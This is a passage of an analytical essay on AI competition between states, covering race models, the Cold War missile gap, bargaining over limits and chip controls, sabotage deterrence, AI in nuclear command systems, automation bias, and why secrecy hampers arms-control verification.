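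Real competitors can also change course after seeing what the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both are in danger whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits for it or the rival to catch up. At intermediate levels either pattern can last, so the outcome depends heavily on what the firms expect of each other. In the model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

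A leader that slows down alone may not slow the race much. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power goes to research would extend it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario as inputs, so they are not forecasts, and governments have aims that companies lack. The model still helps explain why a leader might refuse to slow down alone but accept the same restraint under a rule that binds everyone.

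### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead of them in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), when it was behind. A CIA history (1975) traces the controversy to August 1957, when the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test. Within weeks the Soviet Union also launched the first artificial satellites, Sputnik 1 and 2. American analysts could not see how many missiles the Soviet Union was building, so they estimated how many it could build.

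| Date of US estimate | Soviet ICBM force expected |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Capacity for 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| 1959 estimate | 140 to 200 on launchers in mid-1961 |
| Early 1960 (CIA) | 36 by the end of 1960, 100 by mid-1961 |
| Mid-1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

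The earliest figures come from the reference article *Missile gap*, and the forecast of 140 to 200 comes from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959). The agencies disagreed throughout. In late 1957 Air Force intelligence expected 500 Soviet missiles in 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960, and the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union. As late as September 1961, estimates for the middle of that year ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum published by the State Department.

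John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a former official's memoir, describes press reports that the Soviet Union had hundreds of launchers and the United States had none.

Better intelligence ended the argument over the size of the Soviet missile force. From the summer of 1961, Corona satellites photographed Soviet missile sites, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, supplied documents about the missile programme's troubles. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, this material took time to change the official view because it clashed so sharply with analysts' expectations. In September, a new estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the number to between 10 and 25 launchers.

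The missile gap followed earlier American fears about Soviet nuclear tests and a supposed "bomber gap", according to a popular history by Gresham. The mistaken estimates gave supporters of a larger American missile force an argument. *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, a CIA talking paper, says the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and gives more weight to the shock of the Soviet launches and to public comparisons between Soviet forecasts and American plans. The United States kept building missiles after September 1961, so it must have had other reasons for building them.

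The race continued even after it was clear that the United States was ahead, because the Soviet Union now had a real gap to close. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) judged that Soviet leaders were "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority" and would look for ways to offset it, including missile defences. By October 1963 the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 ICBM launchers ready for use, according to a later State Department estimate.

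A mistaken belief about a rival's AI could last longer than belief in the missile gap did, because photographs can't show how well a model finds submarines the way they can show a missile launcher.

### Bargaining between leader and follower

A government that thinks it is ahead can refuse limits, or it can propose a freeze that preserves its lead. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, argues that great powers have often used arms control to "codify their advantages" while continuing to compete. The government that is behind wants to catch up before any limits are set.

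At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers and the United States offered 60. Jervis quotes a Japanese spokesman who said the ten-point difference would let the United States attack. A negotiation over AI chips could run into the same dispute over relative strength. Suppose the leader has ten units of computing power for military AI and the follower has four. A freeze would hold both at those levels, while a common ceiling of ten would stop the leader and let the follower more than double its capacity. Either proposal would limit the race, and each government could sincerely call its own proposal fair.

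Promises are also hard to believe when power is about to shift. In a dispute over something worth 100, two evenly matched sides would settle for 50 each. But the leader in AI may expect a new system within two years that would let it demand 80. It might promise today to keep accepting 50, but nobody could enforce that promise, and a later government might not feel bound by it. The follower therefore has a reason to act or arm before the system arrives. The leader has a similar worry, since a follower that accepts an inferior position today may reject it once it has caught up.

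What each side expects to happen to the gap may matter more than the gap's present size.

| What a government believes | What it is likely to want |
|---|---|
| It is ahead and pulling away | No limits yet |
| It is ahead but losing ground | An early freeze |
| It is behind but catching up | No limits until it is level |
| It is behind and falling back | Early limits, above all on the leader |

Talks are least likely to succeed when the leading state believes its lead is growing and the state behind believes it is catching up, because both then prefer to wait. These beliefs contradict each other, but each state can find a published estimate that supports its own.

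Péczeli reaches a similar conclusion about arms control for new technologies in general. She thinks Russia and China are very unlikely to accept an American proposal while they believe they can outcompete the United States. Washington could build up its strength before negotiating, but she notes that voters may not want to pay for an advantage their government plans to trade away. She recommends a mix of the two approaches.

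States that lead in AI may also avoid cooperation that places no limits on the technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a state that leads, or that others see as leading, may refuse joint work on safety for fear that its rival will learn enough to catch up.

Rivals have still reached agreements despite distrusting one another. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. Péczeli points out that tight budgets had slowed shipbuilding in the United States, Britain and Japan before the conference, so the treaty partly confirmed decisions they had already made. The powers then competed in other types of ship.

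### What leaders said in 2026

American statements from 2026 fit the pattern of a leading country resisting limits. President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line quoted by Rendall and colleagues, and added that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. At the White House in September, he and President Xi agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. But he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). "Guardrails" can mean anything from safety tests to limits on military use, so it is unclear how much he was ruling out. Even so, his statement is unusually direct evidence that believing one's country is ahead can make a president less willing to accept limits.

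Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on the talks with China, has tried to separate the AI race from the risks of AI. On 20 November he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the same interview he praised an understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, and said that it had "nothing to do with competition". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the remarks.

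Neither the warning channel nor the understanding on human control requires the United States to give up chips or models, or to slow down. American leaders have therefore accepted measures that don't affect their lead, while Trump hesitated over those that might reduce it. Belief in a lead seems to affect what the two governments will discuss more than whether they talk at all.

Chinese officials tend to describe AI as a field for shared development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise the technology. This position also serves China's interests, because wider access would help it catch up. China is competing too. In 2017 its government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear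 bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, American officials who fear such a race could start one by assuming that China is already racing.

### Chip controls as a way to keep a lead

Export controls are the main tool the United States uses to preserve its advantage. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rule also covers overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power on chips they cannot import. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the curbs to test the truce between the two countries.

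Péczeli counts export controls among the informal tools of arms control, since they can slow a rival's military technology. But unlike agreed limits, they restrain a state without its consent and give it nothing in return. China could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to limit computing power was another way to hold it back.

The Armstrong model shows how chip controls could either lower or raise the danger. If they increase the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity stays at 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the risk of disaster falls from 60 to 40 per cent. If the controls also raise enmity to 0.75, safety drops back to 0.4 and the risk returns to 60 per cent. With enmity at 1, the risk would be 70 per cent, higher than before the controls. Nobody can measure enmity between states on such a scale, but anyone who defends chip controls on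 grounds of safety has to consider the resentment they may cause as well as the lead.

The lead may not last. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply of chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If Chinese manufacturers succeed, the United States would lose both the lead and the chance to trade access to its chips for limits on their use.

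### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists expect that no nuclear-armed state would let a rival win the AI race outright. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state sought dominance through superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the model's training, then move to open attacks on power supplies or, in the end, missile strikes on data centres. Because every leading state could expect this response, none would try.

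The proposal is attractive because it requires no trust. It also gives the follower an alternative to racing, because a state that can stop the leader doesn't have to catch up.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme. Physical strikes would be more certain, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either bombing the other over computers that have so far harmed nobody. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also doubtful in their 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined the risks of preventive attack in a paper the same year.

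The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails because the trigger for a response would be harder to recognize. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a bid for AI dominance might look like an ordinary commercial training run. The other side would have to decide whether to attack before it knew what the model could do. Sabotage might come too late if it waited for proof, but acting on suspicion might start a war over a model that posed no threat.

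Preparing for sabotage could create a security dilemma of its own. A state that maintains hidden access to its rival's power grid may want it only as a deterrent, but the rival will see it as preparation for war. If the rival then moves its data centres underground, it will appear to be planning to race without fear of being stopped.

Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it became evident that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself and about to give that rival a decisive advantage. Threats of sabotage might then matter even if they were a poor basis for a stable peace.

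### Can a lead make the race safer?

Supporters of a strong American lead argue that a country must be far ahead to slow down and test its systems without being overtaken. The Armstrong model supports them up to a point, because the leader becomes safer as its lead grows and can be completely safe once the lead is at least as large as the enmity between the rivals. Similarly, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, rivals are most likely to race when they are nearly level. A policy that erased the lead without reducing hostility could therefore make the race more dangerous.

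*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, answers that a state has to race to win such a lead, and that racing uses up the time for safety research that the lead was supposed to provide. The faster AI improves, the less time researchers have at each level of capability to learn how to control it. A state that plans to slow down later would therefore know less about safety when it reached the dangerous stage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also helped write *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and Dung helped write *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, so the three papers are not fully independent.

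The disagreement is partly about whether the leading state would stop. It would need to know that its lead was large enough, expect the lead to last through a pause, and resist officials who wanted to use the lead for something else. The first two conditions are hard to meet with a lead of several months and conflicting estimates. The argument is stronger for a state that already has a comfortable lead than for one that still has to race for it.

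Others reject the idea that one side can decisively win the AI race, since armies are slow to adopt new systems and rivals may steal or copy a better model in the meantime. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which both sides would be best off if neither raced, and each races only because it fears the other will. On that view, governments need reassurance about each other's behaviour more than they need to win.

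If states can tolerate being second in AI, a leader has less to lose by accepting limits and a follower has less reason to cut corners. States may also lead in different fields. Péczeli notes that the United States has a marked advantage in making advanced chips, while Russia and China have shown they can expand their nuclear forces quickly. In principle, each side could accept limits in the field where it is strong in return for the other's restraint in the field where it is weak, provided neither expects to win in both.

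## Why competition draws AI into nuclear command systems

A government can race to build better AI without using any of it in its nuclear forces. Worry about time is the main reason AI enters nuclear command. If a rival's forces seem to be getting faster, the officers responsible for warning and retaliation look for ways to speed up too.

### The adoption spiral

Armed forces want AI partly because it could let them act before an opponent can respond. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, called this operating at "machine speed". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes how a government facing such an opponent might fear losing a conventional war, or its own leaders, before it could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons.

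Decision time then seems to shrink. Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, and a state needs 10 minutes to detect and assess it and 8 minutes to send and carry out a launch order. The leader has 7 minutes to decide. If the rival builds a missile that arrives in 20 minutes, the leader has only 2. Software that cut detection and assessment from 10 minutes to 4 would raise that to 8. Adding AI to the warning system therefore looks prudent, as does using it to prepare strike plans in advance so that nobody has to wait for one.

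A rival can see contracts, speeches and tests, but not how much decision time the software saves. It has to guess whether the software is there to prevent a mistaken launch or to support a surprise attack, which is another instance of the security dilemma. The rival may decide to launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. Or it may give local commanders advance permission to fire, known as pre-delegation. Horowitz names both as possible responses to faster conventional warfare. Either would leave the first state with less time to decide than before, giving it a new reason to automate.

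The spiral can stop at any of these steps. A rival may not notice the new software, or may respond with more missiles or broader nuclear threats instead of faster decisions. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, for example, puts more weight on attacks from the air, explicitly including drones, as a reason to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI connects this to Russian concern about drone attacks during the war in Ukraine, where Ukrainian forces have used AI-enabled drones against bomber bases and early-warning radar. Broadening the nuclear threat is dangerous, but it does not require any AI in NC3.

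### What is known about each state

Official statements and contracts show intentions but don't prove that a system is in use. The most detailed survey, by Saalman, covers only China, India and the United States. For the other six states, SIPRI and Horowitz rely mostly on doctrine, geography and the size of their forces. "None cited" in the table means that these studies give no such evidence, not that none exists.

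| State | Official statements | Contracts and industry | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Military will use AI to speed up human decisions; 2022 policy keeps a human in the loop | Software to reduce false missile tracks; planned tool to merge warning data | AI may already support nuclear communications and bomber planning |
| China | 2025 white paper seeks better early warning, command and "rapid response" | Decision software, text processing and cyber defence, none openly nuclear | AI would help sift warning data; bombers may have decision aids |
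| Russia | Putin described the Poseidon underwater drone in 2018 | None cited | Weaker conventional forces make autonomous nuclear weapons attractive |
| Britain and France | Joint statement with the United States on human control, 2022 | None cited for NC3 | None cited |
| India | 2018 task force mentioned nuclear uses without details | AI in missile manufacturing and warship management | Data tools could help with nuclear planning |
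| Pakistan | None cited | None cited | A vulnerable force could make automation tempting |
| North Korea | None cited | None cited | The same, probably more strongly |
| Israel | None cited | None cited | None cited |

The evidence is strongest for the United States, where it suggests a supporting role for AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards using AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that a gap remained. The 2022 US policy requires a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the President's decision as well as carrying it out, so read literally it also covers warning. Saalman considers it unclear whether the policy still applies, because the Trump administration issued no nuclear posture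 review in 2025. As of February 2026, however, the administration had not explicitly overturned it, and Cotton had repeated its wording in his testimony.

Some of the purchases are closer to the launch decision than others. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a tool to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. One Air Force request, by contrast, concerns upkeep. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* reported in August that the service had requested an AI interface to the maintenance records of its Minuteman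 III missiles. Those records are scattered across 60 separate systems.

The Pentagon does not seem to be rushing to automate nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say this work is "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some work on NC3 cybersecurity continues. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) gives a more worrying account, arguing that the danger lies in "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes to stop an enemy's missiles before launch. The two accounts are compatible because left-of-launch operations depend on intelligence analysis and planning, where the Pentagon is adopting AI fastest.

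Missile defence is another route for AI into nuclear command systems. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported in September 2026 that senior American officers saw a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. Golden Dome is not part of the chain that orders a nuclear launch, but a rival has to consider whether the missiles it had left after a US first strike could get through the shield.

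Chinese military contracts show an interest in AI for command, but not specifically for nuclear command. The army bought machine-learning software for decision-making from 4Paradigm. In 2020 the Strategic Support Force, which then handled cyber and space operations, ordered an "early warning" platform for cyberattacks, not missiles. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic weapons, which would be more directly useful for nuclear warning.

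In *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era*, a 2025 paper from the Singapore research institute RSIS, Mennesson and Harjani note that the main AI policies of the United States and China do not address NC3. They cannot tell whether this is neglect or deliberate ambiguity. Cotton's testimony makes neglect less likely, at least in the American case.

In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) examines Russian doctrine and states that she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. She worries that software built on Western assumptions might classify a Russian signal as preparation for an attack, because Russia understands deterrence as constant pressure, in peace as well as war, through military and non-military means. This could happen even if Russia had no AI in its own NC3.

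Indian officials avoid discussing the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. A 2022 Defence Ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to talk to Saalman about it. India's Rafale fighters have an AI processor from the French company Thales, but that is not evidence of how France or India would order a nuclear strike.

### Horowitz's argument about second strikes

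Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. AI adds speed and endurance but makes those forces somewhat less reliable. A state that can absorb an attack and still retaliate gains little from speed, so it has no good reason to accept lower reliability. A state that expects to lose its weapons in the first half-hour might accept lower reliability to gain speed.

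Suppose an automated launch system adds a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a mistaken launch, but also makes retaliation more certain and so cuts the yearly chance of a disarming attack by four-fifths.

| State's forces | Chance of attack without automation | Chance of attack with automation | Chance of mistaken launch | Total risk with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
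| Secure | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.51% |

Automation lowers the vulnerable state's total risk from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent, but raises the secure state's risk about tenfold. A secure state that wrongly believed it was vulnerable would therefore automate, thinking it had become safer when it was in more danger. The figures are invented, and they don't account for the rival, which would be the victim of any mistaken launch and might prepare to strike first.

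By most accounts, if the Soviet Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. It used no machine learning. A system of this kind is most useful to a government that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they give an order.

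It is harder to show that competition is drawing AI into China's nuclear command system. In 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, the Tsinghua University scholars who saw some stabilising uses for AI, also warned that American technology for tracking mobile launchers was worrying both China and Russia. They thought an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI, and that leaders might have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war. But the best-documented Chinese response has been to build more weapons. SIPRI thinks concern about advanced American conventional forces is probably one reason for the build-up. A state that fears for its forces and has the money can also hide them better or harden its silos.

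Even in the United States, a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI and better sensors could threaten the country's missile submarines. It suggested exploring truck-based missiles as a supplement, which would give an enemy another kind of target to find.

Russia fits this pattern less well, because it has one of the two largest arsenals yet has gone furthest in publicly promoting an autonomous nuclear weapon. Horowitz explains this by Russia's conventional weakness against the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means confidence in a second strike cannot by itself explain adoption. He also suggests that autocratic leaders may like automation because it leaves fewer soldiers who could disobey a launch order.

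North Korea would be the best test of the link between vulnerability and automation, since it has a small arsenal and limited means to protect it, but the evidence is missing. Horowitz treats the link as a question for future evidence. If it holds, the states most tempted by automatic launch would also be the least willing to sign an agreement against it.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

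A state's confidence in its second strike can fall even if neither side puts AI in its nuclear command systems. Drones could watch the roads that mobile missile launchers use, while software combines the images with satellite and radar data quickly enough to follow individual launchers. Sensors could listen for submarines in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and AI could pick out faint signals and decide where to search. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean sought to collect ocean data and train software to outperform people at tracking.

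Technical sceptics reply that after finding a mobile launcher, an attacker still has to send its position to a weapon, and the weapon has to get there. If this takes 20 minutes and the launcher moves at 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was found, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. A weapon that destroys everything within 3 kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but the attacker would still need to track the launcher until impact.

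An attacker also has to destroy nearly all the launchers at once. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the results are independent, its chance of destroying them all is only about 8 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, the chance is about 60 per cent. The defender can also add decoys. The results might not be independent, though. A detection method that worked on every launcher might let the attacker find them all, but if one kind of decoy fooled that method, the attack could fail almost completely.

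Submarines are probably even harder to track. Small underwater drones have little power, and radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so a drone that finds a submarine may struggle to report it. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrow waters, but Horowitz argues that even there, tracking them would require so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, and sees more danger for smaller forces such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

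The sceptics have the better technical case for now, but it may not reassure a government planning for the next twenty years. Chen and Zhu point out that AI could damage deterrence by making retaliation less credible, even if it could not destroy every weapon. The countermeasures they discuss include deception and attacks on the enemy's sensors. Deception might be fairly safe, but an attack on surveillance satellites in a crisis could look like the start of a nuclear war.

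### Automation bias and formal approval

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, in experiments that Horowitz cites. Participants did a monitoring task either alone or with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to flag and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully accurate instruments.

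Nuclear warnings are particularly difficult to interpret because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1 per cent of its alarms will be real. In a severe crisis, when the chance is one in a thousand, about 91 per cent of them will be real. The sensor readings could be identical in both cases. The difference comes from a political judgement about whether the other side would attack, and training on missile launches gives an AI very little basis for making it.

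In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a malfunction when his computer showed incoming American missiles. His system did not use machine learning. An officer with a more impressive system that had been correct for years might find it harder to doubt its warning.

A person can formally approve a launch that a machine has in effect already decided. A warning officer accepts the software's classification of a track as a missile. A command centre reports it in a summary as a confirmed attack. The president reads the summary and orders a launch. Three people have taken part, but none has independently checked the classification. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) lists the role of humans and the danger of an AI system becoming a single point of failure as separate factors in nuclear risk. They need separate attention because adding a fourth person would not help much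 if that person read the same summary.

SIPRI warns that the wording and layout of a display can push leaders towards escalation, even when the software only organises information and recommends nothing. Even people who understand the system well may not have time to check its answers. Agahi points to the American use of AI to speed up targeting in the 2026 war against Iran, and cites a strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 150 people as a warning about unverified intelligence. That was a conventional operation, and it does not show how an officer would treat a nuclear alarm.

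Horowitz expects automation bias to be worst when a technology is new and people think it works better than it does. After some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore a correct warning. With experience, their trust should come closer to matching how well it performs. Training can speed this up. He thinks a little too much doubt may even be useful in missile warning. The need for experience is a problem for nuclear forces, since nobody can gain it from real attacks.

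### Better warning and more time

AI could also make a mistaken launch less likely. Agahi describes software that compares the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Other software could look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings and alert operators to faulty equipment. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and people also make mistakes, especially when they are tired or poorly trained.

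Zatsepina doubts that the benefits will materialise, because they depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. This is a good objection to using AI to interpret a rival's intentions or verify a treaty, but a weaker one to using it to detect faults, since a state can check its own sensors without anyone else's trust.

Lack of data is a more serious problem. Developers have to train attack-warning software largely on simulations, and RSIS warns that the software could mistake space debris or a routine rocket launch for an attack. Officers would still need to doubt alarms from better software. If it cut false alarms in the earlier example from one day in 10,000 to one in 100,000, about nine in ten peacetime alarms would still be false, but officers who had seen false alarms become ten times rarer might easily assume that most alarms were real.

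Extra time to decide would help most in Russia and the United States, which keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes. France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so all three would take longer to fire. Faster assessment gives a leader more time only if the military does not use the minutes saved to launch sooner, and a rival would have great difficulty telling whether it had.

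## Why secrecy weakens talks on limits for military AI

The uncertainty that speeds up a race also makes talks on limits harder. Officials can hardly agree to limit a system they refuse to describe, and they often have good reasons for refusing.

### What states hide

Most weapons, such as tanks, still work after an enemy has learned about them, but some military capabilities may not. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these "clandestine capabilities". In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and American leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability it lost.

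Much military AI probably belongs in this group. If a program found mobile missile launchers by recognising the trucks that travel with them, a defender who learned this could send the trucks by another road.

States also hide weaknesses. Britain opposed international arms inspections between the world wars, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the Admiralty thought them tolerable only while other countries did not know. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote the First Lord of the Admiralty on the "bareness of the cupboard". A state with an AI warning system might similarly want to keep secret which sensor readings make the system mistake a satellite launch for an attack. An enemy that knew them could trigger false alarms or hide a real attack among them.

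States sometimes use secrecy to hide that a programme does not exist, or is much worse than they claim. In the 1980s Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were resisting missile inspections mainly to cover up waste and incompetence. A defence ministry that has boasted of AI-assisted command while its officers still search dozens of old databases by hand would have a similar motive to resist inspections.

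### The choice to conceal or reveal

A weapon can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Green and Long compare such secret weapons to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The machine will destroy all life if anyone attacks the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government has not yet announced it. If a state says that it can find its rival's submarines but doesn't explain how, the rival may not believe it. A demonstration would be convincing, but it might also show the rival how to respond.

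Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and the adversary would struggle to counter it. Their earlier essay gives an example of each choice. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. It apparently kept the programme hidden because the Soviet Union could have fixed the flaws it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Washington published intercepted Soviet air defence radio messages. The interception method was not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

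The two conditions have opposite implications for secrecy about AI. A rival can often patch software or change a routine much faster than it can redesign a submarine, which is a reason to conceal a capability. But if developers can retrain a model cheaply, they lose less when a rival learns how to fool the old one.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman ask why arms control agreements are rare. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both prefer an agreement that leaves them equally strong at lower cost. Fear of cheating is not a full explanation, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

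Their explanation is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Someone who searches a base for banned missiles also sees its layout, its guards and its other weapons. Inspections have to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states will not reach an agreement, even though both would benefit from the limit.

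An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a state gains 4 by cheating if nobody notices and loses 6 if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is *p*, its expected gain from cheating is

4(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 4 − 10*p*,

which falls to zero when *p* is 0.4. A lower chance of detection makes cheating worthwhile.

Suppose also that the agreement is worth 3 to the inspected state, and that inspections that catch every violation would reduce its security by 5. If the security loss rises in proportion to the chance of detection, the state can accept a chance of up to 3/5, or 0.6. Any chance of detection between 0.4 and 0.6 would then support an agreement. If full inspection reduces the state's security by 10, it can accept a chance of only 0.3, which is too low to deter cheating.

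| Situation | Detection needed | Detection affordable | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection costs 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Full inspection costs 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| Same, but satellites alone give a 0.2 chance of detection | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Full inspection costs 5, but undetected cheating gains 14 | 0.7 | 0.6 | No |

In the third row, inspections only have to add to what satellites already reveal, so the state can use its 3 to add another 0.3. The last row might describe a form of AI that would give a decisive advantage to a state that cheated successfully. The example is simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model, in which the upper limit depends on how tempted the inspecting state is to attack or build up its own forces. They also show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to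 cheat.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s avoided the trade-off between verification and secrecy because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in the dockyards. No such treaty limited aircraft. Factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers, so verifying a limit would have required inspectors, whom Britain did not want to admit.

Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

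### Why AI in nuclear command is a hard case

According to Coe and Vaynman, inspectors need the most access when what they are looking for is small, quick to deploy at many sites and similar to civilian products. That access is most dangerous when other secrets are kept in the same place. They therefore expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships.

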